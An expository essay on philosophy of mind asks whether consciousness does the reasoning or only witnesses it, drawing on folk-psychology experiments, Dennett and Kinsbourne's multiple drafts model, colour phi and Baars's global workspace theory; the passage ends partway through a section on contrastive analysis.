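# Does the conscious mind do the thinking? The "movie theatre" picture and its rivals

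## The everyday picture of the conscious mind

The movie-theatre picture is an everyday model of the human mind. In it, experience plays as if on a screen, and a conscious self watches and does the thinking. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have long argued over how much of this picture is right. They agree that people reason and choose, but disagree about whether this happens in the conscious mind, or whether unconscious processes do the reasoning and deciding while consciousness has some other function, or none.

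Ruth, for example, has until Friday to choose between two flats. The one by the station is cheap and dark. The one on the hill costs £150 a month more, gets sun all morning and adds twenty minutes to her journey to work. In the everyday picture, these facts come before her mind one after another. She sees the kitchen in memory, hears herself say the two rents and imagines the walk home in January. As she weighs the facts, she finds that the light matters more to her than she expected and the money a little less, and she decides on the flat on the hill. In this picture, her conscious self is there throughout and does both the weighing and the deciding.

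Many people would also call this the right way to choose. Benjamin Franklin recommended something like it to his friend Joseph Priestley and called it "moral" or "prudential algebra". More recently, the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* defends the same advice, arguing that nobody can leave a difficult decision to the unconscious and expect a good result.

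### Watching and thinking

Ruth's story combines two separate claims. The viewer claim is that experience comes together at one place or moment and appears there to an inner observer. The thinker claim is that the conscious mind does the reasoning, judging and deciding. The cinema metaphor, taken strictly, fits only the viewer claim, because someone watching a film has no effect on what happens in it. If Ruth's mind were literally like a cinema, she would watch the case for each flat unfold and then watch a decision arrive. It is just as possible to accept the thinker claim and reject the viewer claim. Perhaps Ruth does reason consciously, but her memory of the light and her thoughts about the rent occur in different parts of her brain, at slightly different times, and never come together before an inner observer.

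People who describe the everyday picture often blur the difference between seeing one's reasoning and doing it. Masley, in *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, describes a silent observer who sees experience on a screen and also sees its own reasoning directly, like "watching a line of dominos fall while standing above them". That observer only watches the reasoning, whereas the conscious mind would have to do the reasoning to be the thinker. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, contrasts an active conscious mind with "a mere witness of mental activity", and borrows an account of what the active kind would involve from another philosopher, Alfred Mele. On this account, to decide is to form an intention by assenting to a plan, and a person decides consciously if she is aware of doing this throughout the brief time it takes, rather than learning of the decision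 a moment later.

René Descartes held both claims. In his account, fine "animal spirits" carry signals from the senses to the pineal gland, an organ the size of a pine nut near the centre of the brain, where the soul considers those signals directly. *The Cartesian Folk Theater* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2021) quotes a letter of 1640 in which he called the gland the "place in which all our thoughts are formed". He therefore put perceiving and thinking in the same place. Hardly anyone now defends his view of the gland, and many people no longer believe in the soul, but someone can reject both and still believe in a central place. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought this belief was a mistake, called the supposed place the Cartesian theatre.

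*Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (Shepherd, 2014) distinguishes two senses of "conscious", taking the second from the philosopher Ned Block. An experience is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to have it, such as seeing the morning light in the kitchen. A content is access conscious if it is available as a premise in reasoning and for controlling speech and action. The rent is access conscious for Ruth when she can state it, compare it with her salary and refuse to pay it. Usually the two go together. The viewer claim is mostly about phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is defined in terms of reasoning, but it does not settle the thinker claim, because a content can be available for reasoning while the reasoning that uses it is unconscious.

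The difference between process and product matters here, and recalling a name illustrates it. A reader who tries to remember the name of the teacher they had at age eight will probably notice a pause, perhaps a face or a classroom, and then the name. The name is the product, and the process is whatever picked it out from the thousands of names the reader knows. That process did not appear in consciousness. When the reader multiplies 17 by 6 mentally, more of the work seems to be conscious: sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two. But forty-two simply turns up, as the teacher's name did. A defender of the thinker claim can reply that the thinking just is the ordered series of steps, and that the series was conscious. A critic will answer that each step was the product of a process that was not conscious. Much of the argument over the thinker claim returns to this disagreement.

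People can be conscious of the input and output of a mental process but not of the connection between them. Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, describe an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people memorise pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a laundry detergent. Nearly all of them could still recite nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned a pair as the reason for their answer.

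### Belief in the viewer

Writers on consciousness had mostly assumed they knew how many people hold the everyday picture. Forstmann and Burgmer tested how common it is in six studies with 2,057 people in Britain and the United States. They asked whether people think consciousness happens in one confined area of the brain, and after the brain has finished its processing. They left aside the question of a soul or an observer.

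In their first study, 401 people saw a side-view outline of a brain on a screen and coloured in the area or areas they thought contribute to controlling body movement. Then they did the same for consciousness. The instructions allowed for several areas, and people could fill the whole brain with one click, so the answer least like a theatre was also the easiest to give. On average people coloured 26% of the outline for consciousness, mostly towards the front, and 92.4% of them drew a single connected patch. In a second study, 377 British participants started with a fully coloured brain and erased the parts they thought did not belong. They left about 31% coloured, and 82% of them left a single patch.

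The belief seems to be a hunch. Half of the British group said their main reason was a vague feeling that consciousness takes place there, and only 16% chose a scientific reason. Scores on a quiz about the brain did not predict how compact a person's drawing was or how many patches it had.

But the 92.4% figure is weak evidence that people set consciousness apart as the place where everything comes together, because the control task gave a similar result. For body movement, 89.4% of the same people also drew a single patch, which was smaller and covered 18% of the brain. The difference between the two percentages was not statistically significant. People may think that each of the brain's functions has its own location, a possibility Forstmann and Burgmer raise.

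Their third study is a better test because it compares two sides of the same event. Each of 408 people considered one sense (sight, hearing, touch or smell) and coloured where they thought the brain analyses its information and where the conscious experience happens, in either order. They coloured 13.8% of the brain for analysis and 10.1% for experience, in roughly the same region, and the area for experience was more compact. This resembles a large backstage and a small stage, but the difference was modest. The difference in compactness was clear for hearing and touch, marginal for smell and absent for sight, even though the theatre picture is modelled on a cinema screen.

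Two further studies dealt with time. In one, 258 people rated how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that experience comes only after the brain has finished processing a stimulus. Their average agreement was 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint of 4. In the other, 198 people considered what happens when someone sees a tree, and set two sliding bars to show when the brain's computation and the experience each begin and end. The bars started out aligned. On average, people made the experience begin later than the computation by about 3% of the length of the line, and end later by about 4%. By those averages, nearly nine tenths of the experience still happens while the computation is running. People do think of experience as lagging a little, but few of them can have meant that it waits for processing to finish. The aligned starting position may, however, have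 discouraged some of them from moving the bars further apart.

Even this small lag fits poorly with the thinker claim. If experience carries on after the analysis is complete, it is not what does the analysis. If the same order applied to the flats, Ruth's brain would finish comparing rents and journeys before her conscious mind received the result. This is only limited evidence against the claim, since the question was about seeing a tree. A person could consistently believe that the brain prepares the picture unconsciously and that the self then thinks about it, and Forstmann and Burgmer allow that people may put conscious thought first when it starts an action. Still, the timing studies cannot count in favour of the thinker claim.

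In the study that comes closest to that claim, 406 people coloured the areas for conscious and unconscious thinking on a drawing. They placed conscious thinking at the front of the brain and unconscious thinking at the back, and gave conscious thinking the larger share, about 29% compared with 21%. This surprised the experimenters, who had expected people to regard most mental work as unconscious. But the size of a coloured area is a poor measure of how much of the thinking people believe is conscious.

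### Belief in the thinker

Kozuch and Nichols asked more directly whether people believe they can observe their own mental processes. The answer depended heavily on the process.

In the first study, 32 students at the University of Arizona read about people paying close attention to their own thoughts and feelings. In one example, John is deciding to go outside but does not know either that he is deciding to or, in another version, why he is. The students rated whether this could happen on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.09 for not knowing about the mental state and 5.34 for not knowing its cause. They were undecided about whether a person could be unaware of his own mental state, but quite willing to accept that he could be unaware of what produced it. This counts against the common assumption in psychology and philosophy that ordinary people think the mind is transparent to itself.

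Students still treated decisions as a special case. In a second experiment, 99 students rated whether, if they pay attention, they can usually see what leads them to a decision, and what leads them to feel an urge. Decisions scored 5.47 and urges 4.69. A third experiment used real cases, including a 1966 study in which Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks. Those who believed that the pill caused palpitations and butterflies in the stomach accepted four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for the effects of the shocks. Only 3 of 12 reported any such thought. Kozuch and Nichols described the study to students without mentioning that last result, and asked whether the people taking the shocks would have been aware of blaming the pill. Students tended to say yes (5.23 out of 7). Other students tended to say that the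 people who said "Tide" would not have known why (3.19). Half of the 90 students failed a comprehension check, so the comparison rests on about 45, but the gap is wide.

Kozuch and Nichols suspected that people distinguish decisions from associations because they expect to be aware of an influence when it looks like a reason. They told 98 people recruited online about players who gave more in a money-sharing game when either a webcam or a drawing of an eye was at the top of their computer monitor. People leaned towards thinking that the players knew of the effect when it came from the webcam, which is a sensible reason to behave well (3.91 out of 6), and leaned the other way when it came from the drawing (2.71). In a last experiment, on the start of an action, 68% of the students who imagined flexing a wrist at a moment of their choosing thought they would know of the decision by the time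 the brain's movement area became active, compared with 19% of those who imagined recoiling from a picture of a spider.

These results suggest that most people would expect Ruth to see why she chose the hill, but would be less sure that she could say why she suddenly wanted a balcony. Kozuch and Nichols think the confidence about decisions is inflated. Their explanation draws on a finding by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil that people overrate their understanding of zips and flush toilets, and rate it lower after trying to explain one step by step. Such devices have a few visible parts, and seeing the parts feels like understanding the mechanism. A decision also has parts that people can notice, namely the thoughts and intentions that come to mind around it, and almost nothing ever proves a person's account of her own decision wrong. If this explanation is correct, the thinker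 claim would seem obvious whether or not it was true.

Expecting to see the causes of a decision is different from believing that consciousness makes it. The man above the dominoes, for example, sees the causes clearly. Shepherd's 2014 experiments test that belief about consciousness more directly, because they vary whether conscious processes produce an act and ask whether the person acted freely. In the first, 166 people read about Jim, who has no awareness of one side of his visual field although his brain still uses information from it. Jim punches Larry, who is standing either on the side that Jim consciously sees or on the other. Agreement that Jim acted of his own free will averaged above 5 out of 6 when he could see Larry and about 4.2 when he could not. That is a real drop, but on average people still leaned towards saying that he acted freely. It was also hard to remove consciousness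 from the story, since 40 of the 99 people who read the version where he could not see Larry still answered that he was aware of punching him.

In a second experiment, Jim had one hand that he could not consciously control. When his other hand threw the punch, ratings of free will were again above 5. When the uncontrolled hand threw it, they fell to 2.91 for a Jim with a violent character and 2.14 for a peaceful one. Consciousness mattered far more than whether the punch was in character. Some readers, however, may have felt that the hand acted and Jim did not. In the third experiment, 179 people read about humanoid machines that behave exactly like human beings. They attributed free will to a conscious machine (4.98) but not to an unconscious one (2.97). However, the conscious machine felt pain and saw colours as well as consciously deliberating, so the result does not show which of these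 mattered to people.

Sytsma and Snater (2021) argue in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* that "consciousness" in ordinary speech mostly means being awake, aware and in control. They think findings like Shepherd's are better read in that sense than as showing that people require felt experience for free action. This reading seems to help the thinker claim, which assigns control to the conscious mind, but it could also make the finding trivial. If "conscious" already means "in control", people who require consciousness for free action may only be requiring control, with no view about what sort of process supplies it.

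A later experiment partly addresses that. In *The folk psychological roots of free will*, Shepherd had 456 people read about Mr Q, who swears when he is angry and tries not to. The versions varied in whether the mechanisms that restrain him are conscious, whether they work, and whether the laws of nature leave the outcome open. When the mechanisms worked and the outcome was open, agreement that Mr Q acted of his own free will was 5.51 out of 7 with conscious restraint and 4.63 with unconscious restraint. So people saw more free will in conscious control even when unconscious control was equally successful. Whether the restraint was conscious mattered less than whether the outcome was open. Even with unconscious restraint, people leaned slightly towards agreeing that he acted freely.

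In *Not what I expected!*, Murray and Nadelhoffer found people even more relaxed about unconscious influence. In their first study, 280 people read about a man whom an unnoticed influence had nudged into either cheating on a word task or helping a stranger. They rated whether he had free will on a scale from 1 to 9, averaging 7.1 when he cheated and 7.4 when he helped. The study had no comparison case without a nudge, and having free will is not quite the same as using it on a given occasion, so readers may have thought the nudge reduced his freedom in a way the ratings did not measure. Still, the nudge clearly did not lead most readers to deny that he had free will. People with a stronger sense of control over their own lives were also more surprised by the experiments they read about.

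So the thinker claim that people hold is narrower than the one theorists tend to attribute to them. It covers deliberate decisions like Ruth's but not urges and associations, and it allows for a good deal of unconscious influence. Rival theories reject it even for deliberate decisions. On the broadcast view, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed as global workspace theory, many specialised unconscious processes compare the flats, and consciousness is the broadcast of one selected content at a time to all of them. On the explanation view, unconscious processes choose the hill, and Ruth's conscious mind then puts together the reasons she will give her friends and believe herself. On the accompaniment view, which philosophers call epiphenomenalism, activity in her brain produces both the choice and the experience of choosing, and the experience has no effect on anything.

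## Is there an inner viewer?

Someone could accept any of these three theories and still believe that an inner observer views the results of unconscious thinking. The viewer claim therefore has to be examined separately, and philosophers usually begin with an argument that doesn't depend on experiments.

### The regress

Suppose Ruth remembers the sunlit kitchen. A supporter of the viewer claim says her brain displays an image of the kitchen and something inside her looks at it. Philosophers call this small inner person a homunculus, and they argue against it as follows.

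1. A person sees or imagines something consciously only if an inner viewer looks at an image of it.
2. The inner viewer's looking is itself conscious seeing.
3. So the inner viewer needs another viewer inside it, which needs another, and so on without end.
4. A brain has no room for endless viewers, and adding one more never explains how any of them sees.

We have to reject at least one of the first two steps. Making an exception for the homunculus does not help. If it can see the image without a viewer of its own, then seeing does not always require an inner viewer, and we could just as well say that Ruth sees the kitchen without one. Her brain may still contain something like a picture of the kitchen, but the argument rules out explaining her experience by having an inner viewer look at it.

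In *The Cartesian Theater*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky describes how picturing the mind as a theatre quickly requires several inner people. Joan imagines herself in the front row while the things on her mind act out a play, and the pain in her knee moves to centre stage. Then she thinks that she will have to do something about it. That thought puts her on the stage, but she also has to stay in her seat to hear it. The play also needs someone else to write the script and someone to direct. Minsky adds that a person comparing two possible futures, as Ruth does, would seem to need two theatres at once.

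The more promising way out is to reject step 2 and say that the viewer is much simpler than a whole person. In a 1978 passage that Minsky quotes, Dennett himself defended simple homunculi. He argued that they are a problem only if they have all the talents they are supposed to explain, and that getting intelligent behaviour from a committee of "relatively ignorant, narrow-minded, blind homunculi" is progress. One part of the visual system might respond only to edges and another only to brightness. Each could consist of still simpler parts, down to cells that either fire or do not, so the series would end without any member that sees a kitchen.

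This stops the regress, but it leaves the viewer with very little to do, and other parts of the brain must do the rest. If those parts have already recognised the kitchen and registered the sunlight, the viewer does not need to look at anything. It might still collect the finished results and pass them on to speech and memory, but then it would only be relaying information.

The regress argument gives no reason to reject the idea that every content has to reach one small area of the brain to become conscious, because that area need not contain a viewer. Baars's global workspace theory, for example, has a stage but no single viewer. Ruling out such an area takes a different argument, based on how the brain works.

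### Looking for the finish line

Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne made that argument in *Time and the Observer* (1992). They called it "Cartesian materialism" to reject the soul but still believe that the brain has a central place where contents become conscious. Almost nobody defends this belief openly, but Dennett and Kinsbourne thought that many scientists rely on it whenever they ask exactly when a content enters consciousness. *Time and the Observer* argues that no single place or moment marks the entry.

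Over long distances, we can easily say when something reaches an observer. People see distant fireworks before they hear them because light travels faster than sound. But the brain takes longer to process sight than sound. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel measured the difference by having people press a button, and found it to be 30 to 40 milliseconds, about the time sound needs to travel ten metres. So a flash and a bang from ten metres away should reach the observer together, if the button press marks their arrival. If they arrive somewhere in the brain instead, the answer depends on where, because different areas process colour, shape and movement at different speeds. One signal may be first to reach one area and second to reach another, and there is no obvious reason to treat either area as the place where signals reach the observer.

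The brain also doesn't need a common finish line to represent which event happened first. Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrated this with the War of 1812. Britain and the United States signed a peace treaty in Belgium on 24 December 1814, and fifteen days later British soldiers died at New Orleans because the news had not arrived. If word of the battle had reached the commander in Calcutta on day 35 and word of the treaty on day 40, he would still have known from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first. Signals in the brain carry no dates, but the brain could work out an order from what the signals contain, much as a film editor can align a soundtrack with the pictures by matching the bangs to the slamming doors. The brain can therefore represent an event at one time and represent it as happening at another.

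### Colour phi and the rabbit

Two illusions show the difference. If two small lights flash one after the other a short distance apart, people see one light moving, which is how cinema works. The first illusion came from the philosopher Nelson Goodman asking the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the lights had different colours.

Kolers and von Grünau published the effect now called colour phi in 1976. A red spot flashes, and then a green one flashes nearby. *The Logic of Appearance* gives the timing as about 150 milliseconds for each flash and about 50 for the gap, so the green spot comes on about 200 milliseconds after the red. People report a single spot that starts moving and abruptly turns from red to green about halfway across, and they could mark the place with a pointer. They reported this even on the first trial, before they could have learned what was coming. The brain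 cannot register green, or the direction of movement, until the second flash, yet the spot seems to change colour before then.

The psychologists Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick had found something similar in touch in 1972, which they called the cutaneous rabbit. *What you saw is what you will hear* describes a device that taps the forearm five times at each of three places. Each tap lasts 2 milliseconds, and the taps come 40 to 80 milliseconds apart. People feel them as roughly evenly spaced, as if a small animal were hopping along the arm. Dennett and Kinsbourne describe five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, at intervals of 50 to 200 milliseconds. They report that people who receive only the five wrist taps feel all five at the wrist. When the other taps follow, people feel the rabbit leave the wrist with the second tap, although the first tap anywhere else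 comes four taps later, after at least a fifth of a second.

*A Bayesian Perceptual Model Replicates the Cutaneous Rabbit* (Goldreich, 2007) offers an explanation of why the taps seem to spread out. Its model estimates where each tap fell by combining the signal from the skin with an expectation that things touching the skin move slowly. Taps that come quickly but far apart go against that expectation, so the model shortens the distance between them and reproduces the rabbit illusion. This explains why the brain would get the positions wrong, but it doesn't settle whether the person first felt the second tap at the wrist.

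### Edited experience or edited memory?

Anyone who believes that experiences enter consciousness at a particular place or moment can explain colour phi in two ways. The brain might hold back the red spot until the green one arrives, make up the movement in between, and then let the whole sequence into consciousness. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this explanation Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, because the brain stages a false event that the person remembers accurately. Or the person might experience a still red spot and then a still green one, after which the brain immediately replaces the memory with one of a moving spot. They called this explanation Orwellian, after the ministry in *1984* that rewrites the past.

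The Stalinesque reading requires a delay of at least 200 milliseconds before a person becomes conscious of the red spot, which suggests a test. Suppose people have to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected them to be about equally quick whether or not a green spot followed. People respond to such signals almost as fast as their nerves allow, so they must start to press before the brain has registered green. This leaves little room for a hidden delay and seems to favour the Orwellian reading. But a defender of the Stalinesque reading can answer that people start to press unconsciously and become conscious of the red spot afterwards.

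Asking the person does not help, since on both readings she would sincerely report a spot that moved and changed colour. Someone who watched the spots herself could not settle the matter either, because an edited experience and an instantly edited memory would seem the same to her.

Masking produces the same stalemate. If a disc flashes briefly and a ring that fits around it follows, people report only the ring. According to *Postdiction*, a later stimulus can hide an earlier one when the interval between them is under 100 milliseconds. Yet when people have to guess whether there were two stimuli, they do better than chance. On the Stalinesque reading, the disc affected their guesses although they were never conscious of it. On the Orwellian reading, they were conscious of the disc and immediately forgot it.

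The two readings can agree on every event in the brain, including where and when the false content enters. They differ only on whether this editing happens before or after the content becomes conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that this is "a difference that makes no difference". In their view there is no further fact to discover, because consciousness has no boundary sharp enough to place the editing on one side or the other.

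Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne proposed the multiple drafts model in place of the movie theatre picture. Many processes in different parts of the brain settle on contents such as "red", "moving" or "near the elbow", and each content can then guide action or alter other contents. Once one part of the brain has detected that a spot is green, no central judge has to detect it again. The contents form something like a story in many versions, all under continual revision, and no final version counts as the real stream of consciousness. What a person reports depends partly on when someone asks. An early question may interrupt the revision, and by the next day the person may have tidied up the story or forgotten it.

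On this model, the brain does not have to fill in the missing stretch of the spot's journey. It can just represent that the spot moved and changed colour, since there is no inner viewer who needs to see it happen. But a later brain-imaging study suggests that the brain does fill in something. As The Psychologist reports, a team led by Felix Blankenburg placed electrodes along the arms of 13 people and gave them six pulses at the wrist followed by three at the elbow. When people felt illusory pulses on the middle of the forearm, the area of touch cortex that represents it became active, as it did when that part of the arm really received pulses. Dennett and Kinsbourne had already conceded in their 1992 reply to critics, *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, that the brain sometimes produces intermediate states, but they held that such states are part of its conclusion and need no further audience.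 Blankenburg's result fits that answer, though the answer is a weaker position than saying that the brain leaves the gap empty.

Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, investigated how complex a system must be to produce the illusion. They built a network of four simple simulated neurons in two chains, with the input to each chain also inhibiting the other. When two stimuli came close together, the response to the later one could appear first. They then found colour phi in a larger network of randomly connected units, which they had not trained to produce it. They concluded that the illusion may just be a by-product of how slow, interconnected neurons process signals, and may have no special connection with consciousness. This makes an inner film editor unnecessary. But they objected to Dennett that, if perception is physical, some activity in the brain must correspond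 to what the person perceives. The multiple drafts model can allow this, as long as the activity need not happen when the spot seems to change colour, or in the same order as the events it represents.

### How much follows from blurred timing?

Some philosophers have found the conclusion about consciousness too strong, because events in a real theatre have blurred edges too. Suppose a queen steps onto the stage, and a messenger runs on from the other side before the end of her long train has followed her. Who came on first depends on whether the train counts. But nobody infers from this that the play has no definite order of events, or that there is no stage. The same critics point out that Dennett accepts that neither activity in the retina nor commands travelling down the spinal cord are conscious. He therefore also places consciousness in a region between the two, and may seem to disagree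 with the Cartesian materialist only about how large that region is.

The objection is right that the argument applies only within a few hundred milliseconds. Dennett and Kinsbourne themselves wrote that if someone thinks "one, two, three, four, five", the thought of one comes before the thought of two. They also accepted that false memories can be told apart from real experiences over longer periods. If a surgeon secretly gave someone a memory on Monday of seeing a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, the person would clearly not have seen her on Sunday. Ruth remembers the kitchen, later thinks about the rent and later still decides, and colour phi gives no reason to doubt that order.

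However, the region's size matters in one respect, because signals reach different parts of a large region at different times. Their order of arrival therefore cannot determine the order in which a person experiences things. The claim that there is an inner viewer requires experience to come together at one place or moment, and a large region with blurred edges provides neither.

In commentaries published with Dennett and Kinsbourne's paper, several researchers, including the philosophers William Lycan and Robert Van Gulick, accused them of verificationism, the doctrine that a claim no evidence could settle is neither true nor false. They do seem to have argued this. But the red spot may have become conscious before the editing, even if nobody will ever know.

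They replied that conscious experiences are real events in the brain, which can be timed and located up to a point. They compared a person with the British Empire. A particular official heard about the peace treaty at a particular time, but there was no exact moment when the Empire heard, because the Empire consisted only of its officials and institutions. We can say only that it heard between 24 December and the middle of January. In the same way, Ruth consists only of the processes that make her up, so there is no exact millisecond when *she*, as opposed to parts of her brain, became aware of something.

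The comparison works if consciousness is spread out like that, but the philosopher Andy Clark doubted that Dennett and Kinsbourne had established this. Scientists might still discover a property that brain events acquire at a definite moment and that makes them conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this "property K" and said that we would need a reason to treat it as the mark of consciousness. They argued that the only independent evidence is what people report, which fits the Orwellian and Stalinesque readings equally well.

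Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument seems weakest here. Researchers could look for property K using slow, clear stimuli, where everyone agrees about what a person was conscious of and roughly when. If a certain kind of brain activity reliably accompanied awareness in those cases, they would have some reason to look for it in colour phi. Scientists often extend a measure from clear cases to unclear ones in this way, though Dennett and Kinsbourne can call this extension arbitrary.

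Some researchers have in effect sided with the Stalinesque account. According to *Time Slices*, discrete theories treat conscious perception as a series of separate moments, like the snapshots of a video camera. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* explains that this could account for colour phi, because if the person perceives nothing before the second flash, the brain can organise the whole event unconsciously first. Independent evidence that perception comes in snapshots would support this account, but it would not show that there is an inner viewer, since a brain could produce experience in separate moments without anyone inside to look at them.

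Block raised a different objection, suggesting that a single system in the brain might give rise to phenomenal consciousness and that there is more to such consciousness than people's judgements about it. Dennett and Kinsbourne answered that nobody could then locate the system by asking people, since people report what they judge. That would make Block's system hard to find, but it could still exist.

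Experience also seems unified, and the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet thought that multiple drafts could not explain this. Dennett and Kinsbourne said that the many small judgements influence one another and those that do not fit drop out, but they gave few details. The philosopher Susan Hurley pointed out that a theatre does not explain the unity either. Bringing the kitchen, the rent and the walk home to one place in the brain would not explain why Ruth experiences them together.

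### Why the picture seems right

If there is no inner viewer, something else must explain why so many people feel as if there were one. Minsky thought people understand space so well that they use it to picture anything they do not understand, including their own minds. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a more specific proposal, the attention schema theory.

*Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of looking at an apple. Signals about the apple compete with other signals in the brain. If attention strengthens them enough, they become available to the systems that control speech, reaching, decisions and memory. The researchers call this "i-consciousness" (i for information) and hold that it really exists. The brain also builds a model of its own attention and other people's, which they call the attention schema. This model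 helps the brain predict what other people will do, but it leaves out neurons and competing signals. So it depicts attention as an invisible something in the head that takes hold of the apple by experiencing it. They call this "m-consciousness" (m for mysterious).

Their argument starts from the fact that people can say something about themselves only if their brains contain the information behind it. When someone insists that she has an inner experience beyond the processing of information, that claim must also come from information in her brain. Evolution favoured models that are quick and useful, but not necessarily accurate, so her certainty is poor evidence that her description is correct.

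Graziano and colleagues support this with two other beliefs that they trace to the same model. One is that the mind is a kind of fluid that can flow out of the body, for instance through the eyes towards whatever a person is looking at. The other is that the mind has an energy that can act directly on objects. Some people still believe in beams from the eyes, and experiments suggest that even people who don't believe in them behave slightly as if they were real. Investigators, including Benjamin Franklin in the tests of Mesmer's "animal magnetism", have examined such ideas and found no evidence for them. Graziano and colleagues argue that the idea of an inner experience that takes hold of information has survived because it predicts no testable effect on outside objects.

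The proposal is about a mysterious inner essence and is not meant to explain the belief in a screen and a viewer. But an invisible something in the head that takes hold of an apple is much like a viewer, so one idea could plausibly lead to the other. Minsky's explanation covers the stage and the seats more directly. The two are compatible, and either might be right.

Explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false. Brains also build simplified models of apples, and apples exist. To conclude that the inner essence does not exist, one has to show that this part of the model is wrong. The fact that eyes don't emit beams is weak evidence for that, because the same model also represents minds as holding information, which Graziano and his co-authors accept. The explanation can still weaken the intuition as evidence. If people would feel that they had an inner viewer whether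 or not they had one, the feeling gives little support to the claim that they do. The case against the viewer then rests on the regress and the lack of any finish line, neither of which relies on how things feel.

### Thinking without a viewer

None of this refutes the thinker claim, because Ruth can reason consciously without anything in her head watching. Even if her brain assembles each thought from scattered pieces, the thought can be conscious, just as an empire could sign a treaty despite being spread out.

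The multiple drafts model gives some reason to doubt the thinker claim. Dennett and Kinsbourne meant it to cover thought and action as well as perception, and they held that there is no "Master Judge". If the thinker claim means that one central judge makes the decision, the model rules it out, just as it rules out the inner viewer. The claim can still be true if Ruth's conscious mind simply consists of the many processes that make up her conscious thoughts.

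One of the commentators, Michael Antony, took their view to imply that conscious experiences play no part in how the brain works. They replied that the events that make up an experience do have effects, but that becoming conscious does not clearly give an event powers it lacked before. On that view, Ruth's thought about the morning light can help to decide the matter, but not because it is conscious. Baars disagrees, because in his theory broadcast gives a content influence it lacked before.

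## Consciousness as broadcast: global workspace theory

Baars's theory starts from the question of why such a large brain has such a small conscious capacity. A person can hold about seven unrelated items in mind at once, such as the digits of a telephone number, and only about four if she cannot repeat them to herself. As Baars pointed out in *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (1997), a cheap calculator can hold more numbers than a human being. If a different story is playing in each ear, she can follow only one. Yet her brain has tens of billions of neurons, all active at the same time, which keep her balanced, recognise her friends and sort out the grammar of what she hears without her noticing.

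Baars, who called consciousness "the publicity organ of the brain", answered that its capacity is small because its access is very wide. The loudspeakers in a railway station can carry only one announcement at a time because they reach people on every platform. In the same way, each conscious content reaches unconscious systems all over the brain, so very few contents can be conscious at once.

His most striking example is biofeedback. Experimenters pick up the electrical activity of a single nerve cell in the spine that controls a muscle, and play it to the person through headphones. Within half an hour, people have learned to make the cell fire in drumrolls, with no idea how they do it. They only hear the result, while unconscious systems work out how to control the cell.

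### Who sits in the audience

Baars compared the mind to a theatre. The stage is working memory, where people talk to themselves, picture places and plan what to do. Much of what it holds is unconscious at any moment. For example, someone who says a word silently and lets it fade can still recall it for about ten seconds, so the word must have stayed in memory unconsciously. The spotlight is attention, and only what it falls on is fully conscious. The actors are the sensations, images and thoughts that compete for attention.

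Unconscious systems behind the scenes shape whatever appears on stage. For example, the visual system interprets images as if light came from above, which is why a face lit from below can be hard to recognise. Baars also put the director behind the scenes. The director is an executive system, probably in the frontal part of the brain, that guides working memory according to the person's goals and may do so unconsciously.

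The important difference between Baars's theatre and the everyday picture is the audience. In the everyday picture, the audience is the conscious self, which watches the show and thinks about it. In Baars's theatre, the audience is made up of many unconscious specialists that handle things like word meanings, faces, memories and tongue movements. They all receive whatever is in the spotlight, and each responds only to what it can use. When asked to multiply 20 by 13, most people notice a brief pause and then an answer. According to Baars, an actor calls out the question, specialists in the audience solve it, and one of them comes on stage with the result.

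He used pairs of words to let readers experience this. In "tennis: set", "set" means part of a match, and in "tools: set" it means a collection of things that belong together. The *Oxford English Dictionary* entry takes 75,000 words to cover the meanings of "set", but the right one comes to mind at once. The reader is conscious of "tools", "set" and the resulting meaning, but not of any search through the other meanings. On Baars's account, "tools" was broadcast to the whole audience and prepared the language specialists for what comes next.

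Baars also concluded from the demonstration that people must be conscious of two words to combine them. He wrote in 1997 that nobody had shown such a combination for unconscious words. The demonstration alone cannot establish his conclusion, because the reader is conscious of both words in every pair. It does show that much of the work of understanding is unconscious, even when the reader is conscious of the words.

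Ruth becomes conscious of the morning light, the rent and the walk home one at a time. Each time, the specialised unconscious processes that deal with money, mood and distance all receive the same content and respond to it. Their responses compete to be the next thing she is conscious of, until one of them is the thought that she will take the flat on the hill.

Global workspace theory therefore only partly supports the claim that the conscious mind does the thinking. Baars held that unconscious specialists do most of the work of getting through life, and that people are wrong to feel that a conscious self is in charge of it. But he also listed decision-making among the functions of consciousness, because specialists cannot help to answer a question they never receive. A further problem is to explain how a series of broadcasts could add up to reasoning. Later models, such as Lenore and Manuel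 Blum's Conscious Turing Machine, are intended to solve it.

Baars accepted Dennett and Kinsbourne's case against a Cartesian theatre, and said that no scientist was proposing one. His stage is not a single point in the brain, and probably includes all the sensory areas of the cortex. However, he kept an "observing self", and thought that a content might have to reach this self to be conscious. This sounds like the inner viewer again, but it need not lead to a regress, because the observing self is a set of systems in the frontal cortex that receive information, comment on it and act on it, and nothing has to watch them in turn. But if the rest of the audience has already received the content, it is hard to see why reaching one more recipient should make it conscious.

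### Contrastive analysis

Baars supported the theory with what he called contrastive analysis, which compares two mental processes that are as alike as possible except that one is conscious and the other is not. For example, a word that a person says silently to herself is conscious while she says it and unconscious a few seconds later, although she can still retrieve it. Any difference in what the word can do may therefore be due to consciousness. Baars argued that scientists can study something only if they can compare its presence with its absence. Air pressure, for instance, was hard to investigate while people assumed it was the same everywhere.

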